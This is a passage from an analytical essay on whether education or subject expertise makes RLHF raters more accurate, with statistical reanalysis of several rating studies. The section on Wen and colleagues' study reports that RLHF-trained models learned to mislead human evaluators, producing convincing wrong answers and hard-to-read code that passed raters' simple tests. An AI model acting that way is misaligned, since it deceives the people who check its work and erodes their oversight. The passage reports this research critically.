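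About half of the Atlanta group had been to college, so it wasn't a sample of people without degrees either. The obvious control would have been a second online group, without degrees, answering the same questionnaire. Without it, nobody can separate the effect of education from the effect of answering online. The researchers credit both, describing the online platform, together with careful selection of participants, as a catalyst for better results.

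They advise choosing raters who show rational judgment on relevant tasks, and do not mention degrees. Alsagheer, Karanjai and colleagues (2024) report the same study, with the same figures, in a workshop paper, *Evaluating Irrationality in Large Language Models and Open Research Questions*. There they write that their findings underscore the importance of selecting raters by criteria "such as higher education levels". This is almost exactly the degree criterion, and the evidence for it is the 12-point gap on the conjunction problems.

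### Ten graduates mark GPT-4's answers

The second study did collect judgments of a model's output. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) recruited ten people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and grouped them by their scores on a 20-question rationality test adapted from the one used in Atlanta. Each participant then marked 25 GPT-4 answers to new multiple-choice rationality questions as correct or incorrect. The study also included a set of 25 questions written by GPT-4, but the results do not separate the two sets.

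Participants marked the same answers in two rounds. The researchers measured self-consistency as

number of unchanged responses / total responses,

which they call the test-retest consistency score. They measured accuracy by comparing the marks with an expert's labels:

bias deviation = (1/N) Σ |F_i − G_i|.

Here N is the number of questions, F_i is the participant's mark on question i (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and G_i is the expert's label. The score is the share of marks that differ from the expert's. Despite its name, it cannot distinguish bias from carelessness, because someone who wrongly approves a third of the answers gets the same score as someone who makes scattered mistakes on a third of them.

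| Group, by rationality test | Self-consistency | Standard deviation | Deviation from expert labels | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Lower scores | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

Over 25 answers, the higher-scoring group disagreed with the expert about twice and the lower-scoring group eight or nine times. Alsagheer and colleagues do not give the size of each group or the score that divided them. If each group had five people, the 95% interval for the difference in self-consistency runs from about 0.26 to 0.68, and for the difference in deviation from about 0.11 to 0.41. Both intervals are wide but well above zero, so if the figures are right, chance is not the main problem with this study. The researchers report a p-value below 0.01, which is about what these figures would give, but they do not name the test.

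The main problem with using this study to assess a degree requirement is that the participants' education barely varied. A bachelor's degree requirement would have admitted all ten, including those who disagreed with the expert a third of the time. The study doesn't show how people without degrees would have done. If anything, the result counts against relying on a degree alone, because it suggests that some graduates are much better at this task than others.

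### How far the 2025 result reaches

The screening test and the task were also very similar. Participants solved rationality problems, then judged whether GPT-4 had solved rationality problems. Anyone who knows that two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone will do well at both. The screening test was therefore close to a work-sample test and should predict performance on this task. That gives little reason to expect it to identify people who can choose the clearer of two emails or notice a broken web link. The participants also marked single answers as right or wrong instead of comparing outputs.

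Knowing how often GPT-4 was right would also help. If it answered 80% of the questions correctly, a participant who marked every answer as correct without reading it would be perfectly self-consistent and have a deviation of 0.20, compared with the lower group's 0.34. Some of the higher group's success could therefore come from trusting GPT-4 rather than checking it. A table of how often each group approved wrong answers and rejected right ones would settle this.

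One psychology PhD student wrote all the expert labels, so nobody can measure agreement on them, and the deviation scores include any mistakes the student made. Leaving agreement unmeasured is common in the field. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no agreement statistics in their methodology sections.

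Alsagheer and colleagues argue that rationality problems, unlike matters of opinion, have clear right answers. This is mostly but not always true. In one of the stereotype problems, 3 people in a sample of 1,000 live in a condo and 997 live in a farmhouse. Kurt, picked at random, works on Wall Street and wears Armani suits. The official answer is that he probably lives in a farmhouse. Burgoyne and colleagues, who used the problem themselves, concede that a reasonable person might think the description fits condo dwellers 300 times better. The two answers would then be almost equally likely, with a weight of 900 (3 × 300) for the condo and 997 (997 × 1) for the farmhouse. Their published answer key also lists the stereotyped answer as correct for another problem, contrary to their own scoring rule. A second labeller would have had a good chance of catching such errors.

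The grouping is also uncertain. Reliability on the original tests ranged from 0.44 to 0.69, meaning that 44% to 69% of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between people. The rest is noise, so some people could land in the other group if they retook a short test like this. Misplacing people normally makes two groups look more alike, so the true difference between good and poor reasoners would have to be even larger than the reported one, unless chance exaggerated it in a sample of ten.

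The paper doesn't make clear who was in the groups. Alsagheer and colleagues write in their discussion of the results that "legal experts" gave more consistent feedback than "general population participants", but they mention neither group when describing their method. If the higher-scoring group consisted of lawyers, the groups differed in occupation as well as in test scores, and legal training might explain part of the gap. The phrase might instead be left over from an earlier draft or a different experiment. The paper shows other signs of haste. One sentence in the results breaks off after the figure 92%, and the reference list combines the titles of two separate papers in its entry for Bai and colleagues' paper on Anthropic's assistant.

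### Less consistent than a coin toss

The lower group's two scores are hard to reconcile. The group matched the expert 66% of the time, but its reported rate of repeating its own marks is 0.45, lower than the 0.50 expected from tossing a coin. As in the earlier example of Ben, the tired rater, independent marks that are each right with probability p repeat at a rate of p² + (1 − p)², which here is 0.66² + 0.34², or 0.55. If p varied between participants or questions, the average would be higher, because the repetition rate rises faster the further p is from 0.5. So 0.55 is the lowest average to expect from independent marks, and people who remember their first mark or hold a steady but mistaken belief would repeat themselves more often still.

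Chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. With five people marking 25 answers each, independent marks at the minimum rate would produce a self-consistency of 0.45 or less about one time in 80. The higher group's scores are compatible with each other, since an accuracy of 92% implies a self-consistency of at least 85%, and the reported figure is 92%.

Learning between the rounds could lower self-consistency, since a participant who corrects mistakes changes answers. But if the 66% is an average over both rounds, accuracy would have to rise from about 44% to 88% to bring repetition down to 0.45. Alsagheer and colleagues describe nothing between the rounds that would teach participants that much.

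A more likely explanation is that the two measures used different kinds of answers. Bias deviation requires answers marked correct or incorrect. If self-consistency instead compared multiple-choice answers, with four or five options each, an unsure participant could easily repeat fewer than half of them. A figure of 0.45 would then be ordinary, but it would be weak evidence of how steadily people judge a model's answers. A calculation error is also possible. The participants' individual answers would show which explanation is right. The researchers promise to publish their questions, but those would be less useful here.

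None of this directly affects the accuracy figures, and a gap between 92% and 66% is plausible for people who can and cannot solve these problems. But the first result in Alsagheer and colleagues' abstract is that better reasoners give more consistent feedback, and the size of that difference depends on the 0.45.

### Which recommendations the data support

Alsagheer and colleagues' main recommendations are to test raters before hiring them, check regularly whether they judge consistently, and give more weight to the judgments of reliable raters.

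The data give some support to testing raters first, at least when the test resembles the work. The case for checking consistency is weaker. The more consistent group was also more accurate on average, but the study does not report individual figures showing how often consistent raters were wrong.

The researchers did not test weighting raters' judgments, but their accuracy figures can illustrate its effect. Suppose one rater who is right 92% of the time and four who are right 66% of the time judge the same answer independently. A simple majority is right 86% of the time, which is worse than the best rater alone. With the standard weight for an independent rater, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy, the best rater gets 2.44 votes and the others get 0.66 each. The weighted vote is right just over 92% of the time, barely more often than the best rater alone.

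Alsagheer and colleagues also doubt that large numbers of raters produce better feedback. But under the same assumptions, the majority vote of about 17 raters who are each right 66% of the time would be as accurate as one rater who is right 92% of the time. This holds only if the raters' mistakes are independent, and the shared errors in Atlanta make that doubtful for problems like these.

Their remaining proposals go well beyond the experiment. They warn that outsourcing to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines makes feedback culturally uniform, but they report nothing about their participants' countries or cultures. They also suggest that decentralised autonomous organisations, groups run by rules written in shared software, could recruit and pay raters and record their work on a blockchain. The ten participants' marks aren't evidence for or against this idea.

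Karanjai and colleagues had made a more modest proposal the year before, that developers disclose how they select and train raters, choose the examples raters judge, and check quality. The proposal doesn't depend on their test scores, and it would be just as useful if education turned out to make no difference, because disclosure would let outsiders compare raters chosen in different ways.

As of October 2026, neither study appears to have a published replication. A replication testing the degree criterion would need many more raters, both with and without degrees, working on the same items in the same setting. If the true gap in accuracy were a fifth of a standard deviation, the size of the education gap in the Dutch experiment on consistent choices, researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

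## What rating data show about education

Some datasets contain judgments from hundreds of raters. Researchers who collect ratings often ask raters about their education, usually for other reasons, so their data can be used to compare people with more and less schooling. The comparison can measure accuracy on tasks with correct answers, but on matters of judgment it can only show that the groups rate differently or that one group contradicts itself more.

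### Finding the answer in a passage

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 judgments by 1,484 people. The participants came from Prolific, a site for paid research volunteers, in samples that matched the US population on sex, age and race. One of the four tasks has correct answers. In that task, 459 people each read ten passages and highlighted the words that answered a question about each one. The 1,000 questions came from SQuAD, a standard reading comprehension test for computers, and 305 had no answer in the passage.

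Pei and Jurgens compared each answer with SQuAD's reference answer using F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the highlighted words that belong to the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer that the rater highlighted.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "Marie Curie" and a rater highlights "Polish physicist Marie Curie". Recall is 1, because the rater found the whole answer, but precision is 0.5, because half the highlighted words are extra. F1 is then 0.67. An exact match scores 1 and an answer with no words in common scores 0.

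The researchers then estimated how F1 varied with each trait while holding the others constant. The intervals below follow from their standard errors.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| College degree | High school | 0.027 | −0.002 to 0.056 |
| Graduate degree | High school | 0.060 | 0.025 to 0.095 |
| Aged 50–54 | Aged 18–25 | 0.116 | 0.059 to 0.173 |
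| Women | Men | −0.031 | −0.056 to −0.006 |
| Black | Asian | −0.092 | −0.155 to −0.029 |
| Hispanic | Asian | −0.149 | −0.223 to −0.075 |

A gap of 0.060 means six more perfect answers per hundred. Most degree requirements are for a college degree, where the gap is fewer than three answers per hundred and could be zero.

Several other gaps are larger. Pei and Jurgens note that the racial differences mirror unequal access to education and economic opportunity in the United States. Since they controlled for degree level, this explanation would mean that people with the same degree had received quite different schooling. A recruiter who checks only the degree would miss that difference. They also suggest that people with graduate degrees more often work in jobs that require reading. If so, some of their advantage comes from practice at work.

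F1 is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. When Pei and Jurgens checked a sample of errors, they found that most people had located the right answer but highlighted too much text, so part of the education gap could reflect how tightly people highlight. Some of SQuAD's reference answers were also wrong. Among 50 imperfect answers, the researchers found eight where the raters were right and SQuAD was wrong, and two where both were wrong. They also write that the reference was "only correct in 12" of the 50, which would make SQuAD wrong far more often. They may have meant that only the reference was correct in 12 cases, which fits their other counts better. On either reading, at least a fifth of these reference answers were wrong. These errors add noise, but they would distort the comparison between education groups only if one group tended to make the same mistakes as SQuAD.

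### Politeness and offensiveness

In another POPQUORN task, which has no correct answers, 506 people rated the politeness of work emails on a scale from 1 to 5. Some were original messages from the archive of the energy company Enron, and others were versions that participants had rewritten to sound more polite. Compared with people with a high school education, people with a college degree gave ratings 0.145 points lower, and people with a graduate degree gave ratings 0.135 points lower. Rewriting the emails raised the average rating from 2.8 to 3.6, so each education gap is less than a fifth of the effect of rewriting.

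Pei and Jurgens suggest that education brings social status, and that people with higher status expect more courtesy. Whatever the reason, the gap doesn't show that either group is better at judging politeness.

The gap may matter less for RLHF than it appears to, because reward models usually learn from comparisons. A rater who takes 0.145 points off every email still ranks any two emails in the same order. Education would change the comparisons only if degree holders were stricter about some emails than others, and an average across all emails doesn't show whether they are. A constant shift does matter when raters score each output or sort outputs into acceptable and unacceptable.

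For offensiveness, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments, also from 1 to 5. People with a college degree gave ratings 0.015 points lower than people with a high school education, and people with a graduate degree gave ratings 0.052 points higher. Chance could explain either difference (p = 0.51 and 0.07). More educated people therefore rated politeness more strictly, but there was no clear pattern for offensiveness.

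### Fifty ratings from one person

These results come from a statistical model with a random effect for each item, which accounts for some questions being harder and some emails ruder than others. The model has no random effect for raters, so it treats ten answers from one person much like single answers from ten people.

This matters because education varies between people and not between one person's answers. Suppose a graduate happens to be an unusually harsh judge of emails. Her 50 low ratings tell us about one harsh graduate, but the model counts them as 50 pieces of evidence about graduates. The estimated gap may still be right on average, but its standard error will be too small. A common correction multiplies the standard error by

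√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the share of the unexplained variation that comes from stable differences between people. POPQUORN has about 10 answers per person for reading and about 50 for politeness. The table applies the correction at several values of ρ.

| ρ | Graduate degree, reading (F1) | College degree, politeness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 to 0.095 | −0.174 to −0.116 |
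| 0.1 | 0.011 to 0.109 | −0.216 to −0.074 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 to 0.119 | −0.241 to −0.049 |
| 0.3 | −0.008 to 0.128 | −0.261 to −0.029 |

The politeness gap remains even at 0.3, though its size is much less certain. The reading gap for graduate degrees becomes doubtful at about 0.2. The gap for college degrees was already uncertain without any correction.

The results for age suggest that individual raters differed substantially. Compared with the youngest group, people rated emails 0.291 points higher at ages 25–29, only 0.078 higher at 30–34, and 0.169 higher at 35–39. In the reading task, people aged 35–39 scored 0.050 below the youngest group and those aged 40–44 scored 0.072 above it. There is no obvious reason for reading ability to jump at 40. A few unusually good or bad readers in each age group would produce this sort of pattern, and could affect the education groups in the same way.

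Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the offensiveness ratings with random effects for both raters and comments, and included more than a hundred features of the text, such as the number of hateful words. No rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own, although Pei and Jurgens had found differences by age and race. Maurer and colleagues think the change in results may come directly from allowing for differences between raters.

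Their method is designed to pull small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could miss a modest but real effect of education. They also did not reanalyse the politeness or reading tasks, where education had mattered more. Their result therefore gives good reason to distrust POPQUORN's standard errors, but it doesn't show that education has no effect.

In a second dataset, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 1,385 raters judged social media comments. Maurer and colleagues again found no clear effect of education by itself, but the relationship between ratings and hedges (words that signal a speaker's uncertainty) differed by education level. Such differences could change comparisons between texts, because they affect some texts more than others. However, the researchers tested thousands of possible effects across their datasets, and this one appeared in only one of the two that recorded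 education, so it needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

### Education and judgments of harm

Developers depend on judgments of harm to decide which requests a model should refuse. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. More educated raters gave lower ratings, as did men and liberals, while people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones.

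All the recorded traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation comes from the requests themselves, which limits how much any trait could explain. In a separate model, features of the requests explained 27%. Some of the 2.3% is probably due to chance. With 13 traits and only 100 people, traits unrelated to the ratings would be expected to explain about 13% (13/99) of the differences between raters' averages. If those differences made up a tenth of all the variation, chance alone would explain 1.3% of the variation, more than half of the 2.3%.

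Like the POPQUORN model, the model behind the education result has a random effect for requests but none for raters. Here each person gave 150 ratings, so even a ρ of 0.1 would make the true standard error about four times the reported one. The finding that educated raters see less harm is therefore tentative.

### Measuring contradiction without repeated items

A developer would learn more from knowing whether educated raters contradict themselves less. PluriHarms raters saw each request only once, so nobody can calculate their self-consistency directly. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a substitute called the inconsistency ratio.

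They had three language models sort the requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the labels all three agreed on. They then calculated the variance of the ratings (the square of the standard deviation) for each rater and each theme with at least five requests. For example, if a rater scores five privacy requests 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, the variance is 1,000.

The next step allows for the fact that some people use more of the scale than others. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of requests, of the same size as the theme, from everything the rater had judged, and averaged the variances of those sets. If that average were 1,250, the ratio would be

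1,000 / 1,250 = 0.8.

A ratio well below 1 means that the rater gives more similar scores to requests on one theme than to requests picked at random. A ratio near 1 means that the scores vary about as much within a theme as they do across random requests. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as evidence that a rater has stable preferences and a high ratio as a warning that the ratings may not reflect preferences.

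They then tested whether education, income, politics, personality and other traits predicted the ratio, using 97 raters and 2,216 combinations of rater and theme. Their model included random effects for raters. The coefficient for each step up the education scale was 0.008, with a standard error of 0.009, which gives a 95% interval of −0.010 to 0.026.

A negative number would favour educated raters. If each step is one level of schooling, the most favourable end of the interval would lower the ratio by about 0.04 for someone four levels higher. The remaining differences between raters have an estimated standard deviation of about 0.09 in the model. So the result rules out education strongly predicting a low ratio, at least after adjusting for the other traits. It is consistent with a small benefit or a somewhat larger disadvantage.

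Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency can't be predicted from traits a recruiter could check in advance. They report the same pattern in PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models, where a few traits had statistically significant effects that were too small to be useful. They give no coefficient for education in PRISM.

### What the ratio misses

This would be strong evidence against a degree requirement if the ratio measured unreliability, but the ratio may not measure that. Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the requests were. They took a set of risky prompts and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely harmless to clearly harmful. They then selected 150 versions across the whole range, most of them near the middle and no more than two from the same starting prompt.

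An accurate rater should therefore give quite different scores to requests on the same theme. The rater who scored the five privacy requests from 20 to 100 might have judged them all correctly. A rater who gave all five a 60 would get the best possible ratio, zero, without distinguishing between them.

The study's estimates suggest that this is a problem. The ratio varied much more between themes (variance 0.036) than between raters (0.008), as one would expect if some themes covered a wider range of harm than others. The education coefficient is precise, but the ratio may have little to do with reliability.

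A fairer check compares requests that mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues found three such pairs in PluriHarms, and in 16.7% of cases a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Some of these differences may be justified. On average, raters scored the first reactor request 15 points higher than the second, so many apparently saw a difference that the researchers considered superficial. In four other pairs, where the researchers thought one request was clearly worse, the less harmful one scored more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of responses. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse.

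PRISM allows an even cleaner test because some raters scored the same answer from the same model more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly reply to "Hello". The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, since it is hard to have strong views about a greeting. In another 14, the rater could reasonably have applied different standards each time, as with a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

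Neither percentage that Ghafouri and colleagues report is a safe estimate of how often people contradict themselves in this way. In the main text, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM (19.9%) received scores at least 15 points apart, while in an appendix the figure is 24,138 of 43,933 (54.9%) at the same similarity threshold. The appendix draws on a much wider pool, which probably includes different models' answers to the same prompt, and raters are supposed to score those differently. Even among the 136 pairs in the main text, only 65 had identical answers. The paper does not report whether education predicted contradictions on the identical answers or the reworded requests, which are the comparisons most relevant to a degree requirement.

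### Stricter raters look more consistent

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the half of the raters with lower inconsistency ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Across all raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency therefore biases the data towards leniency, whereas random mistakes would tend to cancel out.

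Strict raters may also appear more consistent for a reason that involves no mistakes. A rater who considers the whole subject of illegal drugs dangerous might give about 90 to each of five requests that mention them. A second rater might give 10 to a question about how drugs affect the body and 90 to a request for a recipe. The first rater has a lower ratio and a higher average, but the second has paid more attention to what each person was asking for. If enough raters differ in this way, strictness and apparent consistency will go together, regardless of which raters are right.

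Filtering raters also has a smaller practical effect than the abstract's main figure suggests. According to the abstract, removing highly inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. In the analysis described in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the group scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

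Seventeen out of 150 is 11.3%. The headline figure of 18.7%, or 28 out of 150, appears to add the two results together, but nobody would filter the data by keeping only the less consistent raters. The test also removed half of all raters, although the discussion describes it as removing only the most inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say they do not know whether such filtering would improve a reward model. PluriHarms has no correct answers, so there is no way to check whether the changed verdicts are better.

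If educated raters do see less harm, a degree requirement would make verdicts more lenient, the opposite of this filter's effect. That would change whose standards the data represent, and there is no evidence that it would make the data more reliable.

### From groups to individuals

Even a well-established difference between groups may be a poor guide to a particular person. Drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups is called the ecological fallacy. A recruiter commits it by assuming that an applicant with a degree will read accurately because degree holders do on average.

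Education would be a weak predictor of a person's reading score in POPQUORN. If the published gaps are correct, a random person with a college degree would outscore a random person with a high school education about 55% of the time, and a random person with a graduate degree would do so 61% of the time. These estimates assume that people's average F1 scores follow a bell curve around their group's average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A developer that rejected everyone without a degree would lose many people who read better than some of the graduates it hired.

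The 0.145-point gap in politeness ratings is even smaller relative to ordinary disagreement among raters. If people's ratings of the same email are treated as continuous and have a standard deviation of one point, a random college graduate would rate it lower than a random person with a high school education about 54% of the time.

Attempts to predict individual ratings from demographic traits have also had mixed results. Maurer and colleagues cite some studies in which adding such traits improved the predictions and others, including Orlikowski et al. (2023) and Sun et al. (2025), that found no convincing evidence of a benefit. Maurer and colleagues' own analysis suggests one reason for the mixed results. They took a dataset of toxicity ratings by 4,309 people, split the raters at random into two groups with similar demographics, and analysed each group separately. Only about half of the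 effects they found appeared in both groups. A developer therefore can't expect such patterns to predict how a new applicant will rate.

Li and colleagues measured how much better a rater's past judgments predict new ones. They asked GPT-4.1 to predict people's harm ratings for 50 requests and varied the information it received about each rater. In one version, it received a written profile of the rater's values, a method that Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2025. GPT-4.1 wrote each profile from the rater's earlier ratings.

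| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 26.3 |
| The average ratings of 100 other requests | 25.4 |
| A written profile of the rater's values | 23.3 |
| The rater's own ratings of 100 other requests | 19.6 |

GPT-4.1's prediction error was 23% lower when it saw a rater's own judgments than when it saw the averages. Li and colleagues did not test giving GPT-4.1 only demographic traits, but their earlier result allows a rough estimate. Traits that explain 2.3% of the variation would reduce a typical prediction error by only about 1.2% (1 − √(1 − 0.023)). That figure covers all 13 traits, including education, and uses a slightly different measure of error.

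The improvement from past ratings also shows that people's harm ratings are not mostly random. If they were, knowing how someone rated 100 requests would not help predict how they rate 50 others. Much of the improvement could still come from learning how harshly each person rates in general.

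## Subject knowledge compared with level of education

The rating datasets compare people by how much education they had, not by what they studied. On technical questions, the subject may matter more. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 questions, collected from nearly 1,000 experts to test language models. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A lawyer with a doctorate, shown one confident answer of two and another of four, would have to guess which was right. Searching the web might not help, because the researchers removed questions that a search could easily answer. Someone who dissects birds for a living might know the answer without having a doctorate.

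Cases like this one are the strongest argument for credentials, but they support a degree in the relevant field rather than just any degree. To separate the effect of field from that of level, researchers can hold the level of education constant. For example, they could give chemistry questions to people with doctorates in chemistry and people with doctorates in law or history, and let everyone use the web. Both groups have spent about as long in education and have shown similar persistence, so a large gap between their results would point to knowledge of chemistry. Giving both groups legal questions as well would check whether the chemists were simply more able. Comparing chemistry graduates with people who left school at 18 can't separate the two effects, because those groups differ in both field and level.

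### When knowledge makes the most difference

Suppose a rater knows the answer to a share k of the items. On the rest, the rater goes by how convincing the outputs look, and picks the correct one with probability q. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)q.

The table compares a subject expert who knows 80% of the answers with an outsider who knows 10%. The numbers are only illustrative, and the last column assumes that the outsiders choose independently.

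| Chance that an uninformed choice is right (q) | Subject expert | Outsider | Majority of three outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 55% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 28% | 19% |

The gap between the expert and the outsider is 0.7 × (1 − q). It is small when the correct output also looks better, and three outsiders can then replace the expert. It is largest when the wrong output looks better, and adding outsiders then makes the verdict worse.

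RLHF can make this last case more common by rewarding wrong answers that look right.

### Competent raters and convincing mistakes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after its RLHF training. For one task, they hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right, given a long passage and the model's argument for one of the answers. For the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all with Python experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They could run the program on their own test cases.

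| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, human verdicts on similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passage, general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. When the models had been trained with general chatbot preferences, people accepted 70% of the wrong answers in the comparison. They were therefore right on only 30% of those questions, which is close to the outsider's score in the bottom row of the earlier table.

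The programming task shows how this can happen even to raters with relevant training. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues noticed that people checked each program with about two simple tests. To imitate this, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests available. Participants' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with this simple reward and at 0.49 with whether the program worked. The verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another, and much of this agreement may have come from using the same shortcut. After training, some faulty programs passed every test a participant wrote. The code also became harder to read, which left people more dependent on their tests.

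A stricter degree requirement might not have helped. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people around 15 minutes to read. No qualification would enable someone to read them in three minutes. The programmers had the relevant training, but as students they would not have met a requirement for a completed degree.

Wen and colleagues did not compare people of different ability, so their results don't show how much worse non-programmers, or how much better senior engineers, would have done. Their models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and much weaker than those of 2026. But their results do favour accurate feedback, because models trained on true correctness misled people far less often when their outputs were wrong. Subject experts could bring training closer to true correctness if they had time to check the outputs properly.

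### Do subject experts' labels train better reward models?

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes preference data released by NVIDIA, with 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 general raters and subject experts. Among the subject experts, only those rating questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) needed a degree, which had to be in a relevant subject. Those rating code needed work experience in software engineering, and those rating languages other than English needed fluency.

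Between three and five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first output is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa,

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

where disagreement is the average squared difference between two people's ratings. Kappa was 0.896 for general raters, 0.894 for STEM, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for other languages.

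Wang and colleagues calculated these high agreement scores after filtering the ratings. For each pair, they kept the three ratings that agreed most, and they dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. If five people gave −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3, the data would contain only 2, 2 and 3. With only two options to choose from, at least three of any five people must agree, so this filter would produce perfect agreement even if everyone chose at random. The near-identical scores therefore don't show whether a degree requirement affects agreement.

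The researchers also trained a separate reward model on each group's labels. They tested the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which check whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score.

| Labels used in training | Comparisons collected | RM-Bench, overall | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, overall | JudgeBench, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 63.1% | 69.7% | 59.5% |
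| STEM | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 54.8% |
| Other languages | 8,063 | 82.4% | 66.8% | 69.4% | 59.5% |

The STEM labels did about as well as the general ones with roughly a quarter of the data. This could mean that each judgment by a subject expert carried more information. But the two groups judged different questions, and a reward model might learn just as much from 4,918 general comparisons as from 18,638. The difference on JudgeBench is also tiny. The published percentages fit a test of 350 comparisons, in which case the scores differ by only three comparisons.

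Removing the STEM labels from the full dataset lowered accuracy on RM-Bench from 78.5% to 77.1% but raised it on JudgeBench from 68.9% to 70.3%. On the mathematics part of RM-Bench, removing the STEM labels lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 75.8%. Removing the general labels instead lowered it further, to 74.1%, so the benefit was not limited to labels from people with STEM degrees.

The software engineers' labels produced the worst result on JudgeBench's coding questions. Wang and colleagues suspect their instructions were the cause, because they told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark counts only correctness. If so, the engineers may have judged well by the standard they were given, and hiring more senior engineers would not have fixed the mismatch.

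The reward model with the best score on RM-Bench was trained on labels from raters chosen for their languages. Response length affected its accuracy less. It scored the correct response higher 84.7% of the time when both responses were short, and 78.3% of the time when the wrong one was longer. For a model trained on the general, STEM and code labels together, the figure fell from 84.6% to 59.8%. That model favoured long answers, as Anna did in the earlier example, even though its raters included STEM graduates and engineers. The language group also worked for a different vendor and saw different prompts, so fluency may have had nothing to do with its success.

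For a fair test, researchers would have general raters and subject experts judge the same pairs under the same instructions, then train a separate reward model on each group's labels. Wang and colleagues' data don't allow this comparison because each group judged a different kind of prompt.

### Mistakes in expert-written answers

Subject experts also make mistakes. Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* held graduate degrees in their fields, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching research papers, later audited the chemistry and biology questions, and The Decoder reported that nearly 29 percent of the answers were wrong.

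*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked 321 questions with its own AI agent and some independent experts. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

Phan and colleagues then ran their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, in which several experts checked each question and its author could reply. They estimated that experts disputed about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one expert's objection is enough. The fuller review therefore upheld more than a quarter (7 in 25) of the answers that at least one expert disputed. A developer who paid one expert per item would have counted those answers as wrong. For the whole benchmark, Phan and colleagues estimated that 15.4% of answers were disputed, based on a sample of 300 questions (95% interval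 roughly 11% to 20%).

Experts could write wrong answers to far fewer than a fifth of their questions and still produce these rates, because of how the benchmark's questions were selected. Phan and colleagues accepted only questions that leading models failed, and a question with a wrong official answer passes that filter easily, since a model can match the answer only by making the same mistake. They logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. If each attempt was a different question and 4% had a wrong official answer, nearly all of those 2,800 questions would pass the filter, and they would make up about 22% of the questions that reviewers saw.

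Experts' mistakes can also get into paid training data, because companies such as Mercor ask experts for problems that make a model fail. As models become harder to beat, a larger share of the problems they appear to fail are ones the expert got wrong. Having a second expert solve each problem would catch many of these mistakes.

The reviews also show how narrow expertise can be. In several cases, confirming the answer required something only one reviewer knew of, such as a decades-old paper. A biology degree makes it more likely that someone can judge a question about hummingbird tendons, but most biologists have never studied them. In the formula, k depends on how closely a person's work matches the item, which the name of a degree indicates only roughly.

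### When psychiatrists disagree

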